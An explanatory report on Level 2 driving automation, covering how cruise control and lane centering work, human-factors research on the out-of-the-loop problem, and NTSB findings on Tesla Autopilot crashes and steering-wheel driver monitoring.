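# Cars That Steer and Set Their Own Speed: Crashes, Driver Monitoring and the Out-of-the-Loop Problem

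## What these systems control and what they leave to the driver

The central question in research on partial driving automation is what happens when a car continuously steers and controls its speed while a person stays behind the wheel to catch its errors. Such cars are now common. By mid-2018, adaptive cruise control, which handles speed, was available on 16 of the 20 best-selling cars in the United States, according to Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. Lane keeping assist, the family of steering aids that includes lane centering, went from 1.4 percent of American cars of model year 2015 to 86.3 percent of model year 2023, according to figures cited by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Silence Is Not Assurance*. Neither function frees the driver from watching the road, and what the driver has to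 watch for depends on how each one works.

### Keeping a distance

On an empty road, adaptive cruise control holds the speed that the driver has set. Behind a slower vehicle it holds a gap instead, by means of a feedback loop. A radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that distance is changing. The controller compares the distance with a target and sets an acceleration, the acceleration changes the distance, and the radar measures again. The target grows with speed:

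desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

The standstill distance is the space between the bumpers when both cars have stopped. The driver picks the time gap, in seconds, from a few settings. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) traces the preference for a time gap over a fixed distance to studies from the mid-1990s, which showed that cars holding a constant distance cannot keep a line of traffic stable. The international standard for these systems, ISO 15622, recommends time gaps between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds.

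A common model of the controller then sets the acceleration from two errors:

acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed)

Manufacturers keep their controllers secret, so Gunter and colleagues drove a 2015 electric luxury car behind a lead car that made planned speed changes, then fitted the model to the measurements. For the longest following setting, the best fit was k₁ = 0.0131 per second squared, k₂ = 0.2692 per second, a time gap of 1.69 seconds and a standstill distance of 7.57 metres. With those values, the model matched the car's measured speed to about 0.3 metres per second and its gap to about 3 metres.

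A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) on that setting has a desired gap of 7.57 + 1.69 × 30, or about 58 metres. If the vehicle ahead is also doing 30 and the gap is 58 metres, both errors are zero and the car holds its speed. If the vehicle ahead then drops abruptly to 25 metres per second, the gap is still right at first, so the first term contributes nothing, and the second gives 0.2692 × (−5), a deceleration of about 1.35 metres per second squared. After one second of that, the car has slowed to 28.65 metres per second and the gap has shrunk by about 4 metres. The formula now gives a gentler deceleration of about 1.0, nearly all of it still from the difference in speed. The car eventually settles at 25 metres per second with a gap of about 50 metres. The gap term is weak, adding only 0.13 metres per second squared of braking when the car is 10 metres too close. *Physics-augmented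 models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (2021) adds a third term, proportional to the difference between the set speed and the actual speed, for when no vehicle is ahead.

Real systems lag behind the formula. Korbmacher and colleagues report track tests of five cars from four manufacturers in which the response took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres during a two-second lag. Lags also add up along a line of cars. In a test with eight vehicles, a 6 mph dip in speed at the front grew to 19 mph by the back. The last car fell below its cruise control's minimum operating speed, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over.

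### Keeping the lane

Lane centering steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, divide the work into three stages. A camera finds the lane lines (perception), software works out a path between them (planning), and a motor turns the steering (control). Their analysis draws on *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of 389.1 hours of driving from 62 production models. On gentle roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane centre.

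Each stage can fail, and the dataset has an example of each. Perception failed on pale concrete with white markings, where the camera could not pick out the line from the pavement. The car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on the left. Planning failed at a merge where the right-hand marking moved away. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly but still wandered 0.4 metres before its lane keeping disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off, and Wang and colleagues guess that its planner was following the unbroken left-hand line. Control failed on a sharp left-hand bend, where an Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide. For safety, manufacturers limit how hard and how fast the motor can turn the wheel, and within those limits the car could not turn in fast enough.

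These cases show that a car may hold its lane almost perfectly for an hour and then need the driver to correct it within a second or two. The researchers selected the cases because something had gone wrong, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Level 2 and its neighbours

SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions regulators use, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A car using only adaptive cruise control or only lane centering is at Level 1. With both running together, it is at Level 2, partial automation. In its chart of the levels, SAE International (2022) tells the driver, "You must constantly supervise these support features". Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes it as cruise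 control combined with lane centering, with a camera that monitors the driver. BlueCruise needs visible markings on both sides of the lane, and it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the system is responsible for watching the road. The car drives itself under set conditions, and the person may stop supervising but must drive when the system signals a request to do so. An early SAE summary, *Automated driving*, defines such a request as a notification that the driver should "promptly begin or resume" driving. A Level 2 system may also sound warnings, but its driver cannot rely on them, because the driver is responsible for noticing what the system has missed.

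Automatic emergency braking belongs to neither level, since it brakes only when a collision seems imminent. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) does not count such functions as driving automation, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. The chart in SAE Update (2022) puts emergency braking at Level 0. From Level 3 upward, according to the 2021 edition of SAE International's taxonomy, avoiding crashes is part of what the automated system does. In a Level 2 car, emergency braking remains a separate function, sometimes with its own switch. A Mach-E driver, for example, could turn it off and keep using BlueCruise.

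### Why a stopped car is hard

A car that can follow traffic at 70 mph often will not brake for a vehicle standing in its lane. The failure occurs before the control loop acts, when the system decides whether the object ahead is a vehicle. If the loop received the stopped car as its target, it would brake hard. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stationary car 150 metres ahead, the formula above gives a deceleration of nearly 7 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. The exact figure means little, since Gunter and colleagues fitted the model only to moving lead cars.

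Radar measures speed well, so a moving vehicle stands out from the scenery. A stopped vehicle is harder to pick out because it approaches at the same speed as road signs, bridges and guard rails, which also return echoes. Height would help to separate them, but automotive radars cover only a small vertical angle. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) explains that they therefore struggle to tell an obstacle from a structure the car can drive under. The paper also mentions a survey in which Tesla owners reported "phantom braking" for this reason, among others.

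The more certainty a designer requires before the car brakes, the less often it will brake for bridges, but the more stopped vehicles it will miss. Designers have reason to require more certainty because cars pass far more bridges and signs than stopped vehicles. To use made-up numbers, suppose a car passes a thousand roadside structures for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and the software mistakes one structure in a hundred for a vehicle. The car will then brake unnecessarily ten times for every real obstacle, with traffic close behind.

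The choice is harder at higher speeds. Braking at a steady 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 140 metres from 65 mph. At 65 mph, the system must therefore decide from about twice as far away, where its sensors are less reliable.

Ford told the NTSB that above 65 mph its adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, even when the sensors have detected them. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so the rule doesn't cover a car that brakes to a halt while the radar is tracking it. Ford said it chose this design because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can cause false alarms, and because sudden braking affects surrounding traffic. Below 65 mph the system can brake for stationary vehicles, but only if the detection confidence is high enough. The owner's manual warned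 that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

Emergency braking may not cover the gap at high speed. The manual listed the Mach-E's emergency braking as working for vehicles up to the car's top speed, but the system needed strong agreement between radar and camera before it would brake. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level of agreement for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. The NTSB did not test that claim, but looked at the rating tests of the time. For a stopped car ahead, the two American programmes tested emergency braking at up to 25 mph and the European one at up to about 50 mph, so a good rating was little guide to how a car would brake at 70 mph.

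Hands-free BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the cruise control would ignore a car that was already stopped in the lane, and emergency braking might well not activate, so the driver was the only dependable safeguard. In early 2024, two Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people.

Ford says it weighs false alarms in line with the rest of the industry. That is plausible, given the physics, but the 65 mph figure is Ford's own and doesn't establish what thresholds other makers use. A federal standard will narrow the gap from September 2029, when it takes effect for most new light vehicles. It requires emergency braking to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to 90 mph, including in darkness. Above 62 mph, it does not specify how much the car must slow before impact.

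### When control comes back

A takeover is the return of control from the system to the driver, with or without a warning. A warning that tells the driver to take over is a takeover request. In a silent failure, the system gives no warning, and the driver has to notice that the car is not doing what it should. Cruise control that doesn't respond to a stopped vehicle looks like a silent failure to the driver, even when it was designed to ignore stopped vehicles.

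Lane keeping can also fail without alerting the driver, and Yang and colleagues tried to measure these failures. Most cars with lane keeping show on the dashboard whether the system detects the lane lines. Using 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 models from three manufacturers, the researchers compared that display with the driver's steering and with the confidence of an independent camera system viewing the same road. By their estimate, the display showed the lines as not detected in only 47 percent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. When the display showed the lines as detected but the independent camera system had low confidence and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when the display and the camera system agreed.

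The 47 percent is an estimate, because nobody can say for each second whether the lines were perceivable. It comes from a statistical model that uses the pattern of agreement among the three signals and assumes their errors are independent. If both cameras tend to miss the same worn line at the same moment, the true share is probably lower.

A driver monitoring system is the usual safeguard against inattention. It measures the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel or tracks their eyes and head with a camera, and warns them if they seem inattentive.

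Two American agencies deal with crashes involving these systems. The NTSB investigates individual accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator. It writes the binding vehicle standards, including the one on emergency braking, and looks for safety defects. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. The NTSB doubts that the resulting database is complete. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars and then to require systems that met them. By March 2026 the United States still had no such standards,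 and the NTSB replaced its request with a more detailed one.

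## What human-factors research predicted, 1983 to 2015

Long before ordinary cars could steer themselves, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had examined jobs in process plants and aircraft cockpits that were much like a Level 2 driver's. They concluded that people do such jobs badly, and they had a theory of why. They called someone who no longer follows a process closely enough to take it over well "out of the loop".

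### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants where automatic controllers had replaced manual control. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, mostly watching the controller and taking over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Takeover also calls for more skill than usual, because something is probably already wrong with the process by then.

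To control a process well, an operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to build up that understanding. Someone who has to take over immediately must act without it.

Her case against monitoring rests on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950. As she read them, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

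A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific. The pilot did not notice because the autopilot was correcting for it. When the autopilot gave out, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, a driver whose hands are off the wheel in a tightening bend cannot feel the lane-centering motor approach its limit.

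Her advice depended on how fast a process can go wrong. An operator can take over manually if there are several minutes to find out what is happening. A failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, heavily practised reactions can give the operator more time, but they require frequent training on a realistic simulator.

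A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead will reach it in five seconds, which is very fast on Bainbridge's scale. But braking is about as well practised as any emergency response most adults have, and a driver who is looking ahead can often see the obstacle more than five seconds before reaching it.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and other people's studies rather than from an experiment of its own, and it states some claims more strongly than the evidence allows. For instance, the half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a driver in motorway traffic has plenty to look at.

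### Complacency

A person may also stop checking a machine because it has behaved predictably so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people, who used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

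After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than people whose automation kept changing in reliability. Because the comparison is between constant and changing reliability, it does not by itself show that people check less as automation gets better. That is plausible, since people have few reasons to check a machine that rarely errs, but it needs other evidence.

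When watching the systems was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This fits poorly with Bainbridge's view of vigilance, which predicts trouble when a person has nothing to do but watch. Session length may explain part of the difference, because the sessions lasted 30 minutes, roughly the limit she gave for effective watching. The disagreement matters for cars because a driver relieved of steering and speed control officially has only the road to watch. If Parasuraman and colleagues are right, that driver should do well for at least half an hour, and the danger begins when the driver picks up a phone and has two tasks again, whereas Bainbridge's view implies that taking the phone away will not be enough to keep the driver attentive.

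The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency among experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's bad advice or overlook what it fails to flag. Neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, which suggests that a warning in the owner's manual would not prevent it either.

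### How a person falls out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) proposed an explanation for these observations based on situation awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. A driver with good situation awareness sees brake lights in the distance, understands that a queue is forming and expects to have to stop.

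In their account, automation lowers situation awareness in several ways. People watch less because their vigilance lapses or they have become complacent. They process information passively, looking at decisions the machine has already made instead of working out their own. The machine also changes the feedback they get. A driver who is no longer steering, for example, has to see how the car responds instead of feeling it through the wheel. In each case, the person begins a takeover knowing less about the situation, so they respond later or less well.

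The experiment automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. Participants had different amounts of control over those decisions, and then the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control participants had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Their ratings of their own workload did not change with the degree of automation, so having too little to do is not an obvious explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, which would mean that a person could look at the right place the whole time and still be unprepared.

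The person also has to keep track of the automation. A slide presentation from SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case of pilots losing track of which mode their system was in. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.3 degrees. A driver who believes lane centering is on when it has switched off would make the same kind of error.

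### Keeping people partly in charge

If passivity is the problem, leaving some of the work to the person might help. Kaber and Endsley split control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They divided these functions between person and computer to define ten levels of automation, six of which appear here.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
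|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

These levels are unrelated to SAE's. An SAE Level 2 car would fall near supervisory control on this scale, because the system chooses and carries out the steering and braking while the driver monitors alongside it.

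Thirty university students tried the ten levels in a simulation where coloured boxes moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes in time and were penalised for letting them through. There were always more boxes than they could eliminate, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

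During normal operation, students handled the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out actions, at levels 2 and 3. They missed the most boxes under manual control. After a failure, they recovered better if they had been carrying out actions themselves. They recovered more slowly from batch processing and automated decision making, where they lined up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were thinking about the boxes still to come and missed what was happening in front of them.

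The situation awareness results contradicted the simple version of the theory. Understanding was significantly better at the levels where the student did not have to choose the strategy alone, including full automation. Perception and anticipation did not differ significantly between levels. Kaber and Endsley attributed the better understanding to the students having less to do and so more time to take in the situation. Automation can therefore help awareness, provided that people spend the spare attention on the task.

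The failures in this experiment also came far more often than a good car's would, three times in ten minutes, so the students must have learned to expect them. The experiment is informative about how the division of work affects recovery, but it provides little evidence about recovery from a failure that comes after months without one.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over later stages. The stages were, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

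The experiments had measured very different things, so the researchers compared rankings. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

With three systems there are three pairs. If performance after a failure gets worse at every step up in automation, all three pairs are in opposite order and tau is −1. If one pair goes the other way, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. The averages across experiments were:

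| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine operation | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance after it failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall further.

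The pattern looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared systems on either side of the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses or carries out actions. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A forward-collision warning falls before that boundary, and lane centering falls well past it. However, the figures for individual experiments indicate that the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis.

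Tau measures how consistently the results follow the degree of automation, not the size of the effect in seconds or errors. The evidence for the drawbacks is also weaker than the evidence for the benefits. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, the results for failures and for situation awareness would both have missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. However, the researchers treated every non-significant difference as a tie, so they may have understated real effects in small experiments.

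The individual results are mixed too. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no relation in four and rose in two. The larger rise came from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to be the full account of the experiment with the coloured boxes. Its tau was +0.60 for situation awareness, almost zero for performance after a failure and +0.80 for workload. Participants therefore reported more work under more automation, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that automation helped them by reducing their work.

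By contrast, tau in the Endsley and Kiris experiment was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after failure. Endsley worked on both studies, but they used different tasks. How much a person loses by handing over control evidently depends a good deal on the task.

### From control rooms to cars

None of these founding experiments involved driving, and a car differs from a control room in ways that both help and hinder the person supervising the automation. Drivers still do some of their driving by hand, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of a plant operator who only watches. They also see the road directly instead of inferring conditions from dials. But drivers usually have seconds to intervene, while Bainbridge's operators might have minutes, and nobody trains drivers for the job. Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the most training,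 because its operators get the least practice at intervening.

The research supports some of the following predictions for cars better than others.

1. Drivers watch the road less as the system becomes more reliable. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) later called the general problem an automation conundrum: the more reliable and robust a system becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to take over successfully. The prediction would be in trouble if drivers' attention to the road held steady over months of use, or if they watched a dependable system as closely as an erratic one. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests looking at what else drivers are doing, since people in that study missed failures only when they had other tasks.

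2. Drivers who take over from automation respond later or less well than drivers who were already in control. A slow takeover proves nothing on its own, because some situations are hard for everyone. The comparison has to be with manual drivers who meet the same event with the same time budget, meaning the time between the first sign that they must act and the moment when action is too late. If the two groups avoided the hazard equally often and equally smoothly, the prediction would be wrong. Experiments on takeover times have since made many such comparisons.

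3. More automation gives better routine performance and worse performance when it fails. A car that did more of the driving, and whose drivers nonetheless recovered as well as drivers of a simpler car, would count against this. A fall in the overall crash rate would not. Suppose that a better system fails a tenth as often and that each failure is twice as likely to end in a crash. Crashes from failures would then drop by 80 percent, even though drivers had become worse at dealing with each one.

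4. Drivers handle rare failures worst. This follows from Bainbridge's argument about practice and from the finding that steady automation breeds complacency, but the direct evidence was weak, since experimenters can't easily wait months for something to go wrong. The most telling case is the first failure after a long faultless run, because each later one teaches the driver to expect another. If drivers coped with that first failure as well as with the third or fourth, rarity would not be the problem.

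5. Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road do not guarantee that a driver is ready. Operators can fill in a log without noticing what they write, and passive processing could leave a driver looking at a stopped car without grasping that the system will not brake for it. The idea of checking attention by machine is an old one. Bainbridge mentions a 1981 proposal to have a computer monitor operators' eye movements and check that they were scanning their instruments properly. Evidence that drivers with their eyes on the road nearly always react in time, and that serious failures to respond happen almost only when they are looking elsewhere, would count against the prediction. A crash in which the driver was looking away tells us nothing either way, because the prediction allows that looking at the road may be necessary and denies only that it is enough.

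## The first fatal crashes and steering-wheel monitoring, 2016 to 2019

Accident investigators began collecting evidence on these predictions in 2016 from cars with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centering function called Autosteer. Between May 2016 and March 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes of Teslas with Autopilot switched on. Three of the drivers died, and none of the four responded to the hazard in time. Autopilot monitored drivers' engagement by sensing the force of their hands on the steering wheel, so its records contain a good deal of information about drivers' hands but very little about where they were looking.

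### Two trucks crossing the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S was travelling east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its 40-year-old driver.

The Tesla driver should have been able to see the truck. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the road was straight and dry, the weather was clear and the sun was behind the car. From the crest of a slight hill, he had a clear view for 1,132 feet, or up to 10.4 seconds at his speed. A witness said the Tesla had already come over the crest when the truck began to turn, so he had somewhat less time to see that the truck was a danger. Investigators still concluded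 that either driver could have prevented the crash.

The Tesla's forward-collision warning and emergency braking were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and nothing in the recorded data indicates that any system detected the truck. NHTSA's own inquiry found no warning, no automatic braking and no attempt by the driver to brake or steer. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, none said that it had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016.

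The driver's last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds and more than two miles before impact, was to raise the cruise control's set speed to 74 mph. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of that time.

The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention from relying too much on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

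Almost three years later, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, also in Florida. Early on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 was heading south when a truck pulled out of a private driveway without stopping to cross the highway. The car struck the semitrailer and went underneath, losing its roof. The Model 3's 50-year-old driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) confirms from the car's data that Autopilot was engaged. The driver took no evasive action, and the critical events took less than ten seconds.

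The NTSB again found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot. This time it listed more contributing factors. Besides a design that let the driver disengage from driving, they included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits.

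### A fire truck and a concrete barrier

The other two crashes happened in California in early 2018, and in both of them the Tesla had been following another vehicle.

On the morning of 22 January, a fire truck was parked diagonally across a carpool lane in Culver City, with its emergency lights on, because of an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway. A Tesla Model S was approaching behind another vehicle. That vehicle moved right to go around the fire truck, but the Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. Nobody was in the fire truck, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

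This is the stopped-vehicle problem, made harder because the vehicle in front leaves the lane. The system then either detects the stationary object ahead or treats the road as clear and speeds up to the set speed. The forward-collision warning sounded only about 0.49 seconds before impact, when the Tesla was roughly 7 metres away, and emergency braking never activated. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance, his use of Autopilot in ways Tesla had warned against, and a design that let him disengage from driving. It had called that design a contributing factor at Williston, but here it included the design in the probable cause.

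The crash in Mountain View two months later killed a 38-year-old software engineer on his way to work. His Model X was in a carpool lane, just to the right of a lane that left the highway. Between the two lanes lay a gore, a widening triangle of pavement that traffic is not supposed to enter, with a concrete barrier at its far end. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds:

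| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier's crash cushion | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | – | 64 to 66 mph | The car followed another vehicle about 83 feet ahead |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | – | Autosteer turned left, into the gore |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | 61.9 mph | Cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph |
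| 0 | 0 | 70.8 mph | Impact |

The car last detected the driver's hands on the wheel about six seconds before impact, as it entered the gore. He did not brake or steer. The car did not warn him that it was leaving its lane. It also gave no collision warning and did not apply emergency braking, because those systems were designed to recognise vehicles rather than barriers.

He still had time to act when the car began to accelerate. Assuming hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, he could have stopped before the barrier by pressing the brake within about 1.8 seconds. A small steering correction two seconds earlier would have kept the car in its lane.

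Investigators never established exactly why Autosteer turned left. The line on the right side of the gore was worn, and the one on the left was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost track of the lane, locked on to the clearer line, or both. It was a perception failure of the kind described earlier.

A damaged crash cushion contributed to the death, though not to the steering error. A Toyota Prius had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the highway department had not yet replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. Cars had struck it at least five times in the three years before his crash, once fatally, so drivers also crashed there for other reasons.

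He also knew about the fault. His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had repeatedly steered towards the gore. Four days before his death, he wrote to the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data contain two incidents that appear to match, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times, Autosteer pulled left and he corrected it within two seconds, with his hands on the wheel.

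A strategy game was the frontmost application on his phone when he crashed on 23 March. In the 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone used 204 kilobytes of data a minute, and online play typically uses about 200. Phone logs show that the same game was active during his commute on each of the four previous days, at times when Autopilot was on. The logs do not show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed.

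The NTSB named two probable causes: Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It said ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed by making it easier for him to become complacent.

### How the wheel check works

The weight of a driver's hands usually twists the steering wheel slightly, even when the driver isn't trying to steer. If Autosteer detects enough of this twisting force, or torque, it registers the driver's hands as being on the wheel. This torque is well below the amount needed to override the system.

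A timer runs while the system detects no torque. In the Mountain View car, using the turn signal, the cruise control lever or a button on the wheel also reset it. If the timer reached its limit, a light flashed on the instrument panel with a message asking the driver to apply light force to the wheel. If the driver still did not respond, a chime sounded 15 seconds later and a second chime 10 seconds after that. After another 5 seconds, the car sounded a continuous chime, switched on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane. If three alerts reached the audible stage within an hour, Autosteer switched off and stayed off until the driver restarted the car.

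The time before the first alert depended on speed, the type of road and whether there was a vehicle ahead, among other things. It also changed a good deal between software versions, and Europe set a much shorter limit:

| Software or rule | Time without detected hands before the first visual alert |
|---|---|
| Williston car, version 7.1 | 1 to 5 minutes above 45 mph; at lower speeds, no alert except on some curves |
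| Version 8, September 2016, on roads Tesla classed as preferred | 2 minutes above 45 mph, or 3 behind another vehicle; 10 minutes at 8 to 45 mph |
| Mountain View car, in the conditions of the crash | 3 minutes |
| Tesla software in early 2020 | 60 seconds at 25 mph; 10 seconds at 90 mph |
| United Nations regulation used in Europe | 15 seconds at most |

On the Mountain View settings, a driver could go 3 minutes without an alert and 3 minutes 30 seconds before the car began to stop, by which time a car at 65 mph would have traveled nearly four miles. The system allowed drivers the most time when they were behind another vehicle. That looks unwise after Culver City and Mountain View, where the car stopped following the vehicle ahead just before the crash.

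The final step, stopping the car, can itself be dangerous. In a statement attached to the NTSB's Williston report, board member Christopher Hart objected that a car halted in a fast lane risks being hit by other vehicles. He asked whether that was any better than letting an unresponsive driver continue at speed. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, joined the statement. Level 2 cars often fail to brake for stationary vehicles, so a car stopped this way is a hazard to other inattentive drivers using these systems.

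### Why torque is weak evidence of attention

The car uses steering-wheel torque to judge whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, but supervising a Level 2 system depends mostly on the eyes. A driver can pass the check by keeping a hand on the wheel while reading. An attentive driver may also get a warning, because hands resting lightly on the wheel may produce too little torque to register.

Drivers can respond to the alerts without supervising the car, as the Williston driver appears to have done. During the trip, the car displayed the visual alert seven times. Six of those alerts progressed to the first chime, and none reached the second. The car also detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for an average of less than four seconds each. The matching numbers suggest that he touched the wheel after each alert and then let go.

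The Mountain View driver would have looked much better by this measure. Autopilot sensed torque about 66 percent of the time it was on during his last trip, and 57 percent of the time in the final minute. Yet the evidence that he was doing something else is much stronger than it is for the Williston driver. The two cases show that a high torque reading does not guarantee attention, though they cannot establish a general relationship between the two.

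With these timers, even a perfect hand sensor would have warned drivers too late. NHTSA found that in most of the crash events it evaluated, drivers had less than 3 seconds to detect the danger and react. The Mountain View driver had received two visual alerts and one audible alert earlier in the trip, but he received none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands were off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. When the car turned into the gore, his hands had been undetected for only a moment, so the timer had hardly started.

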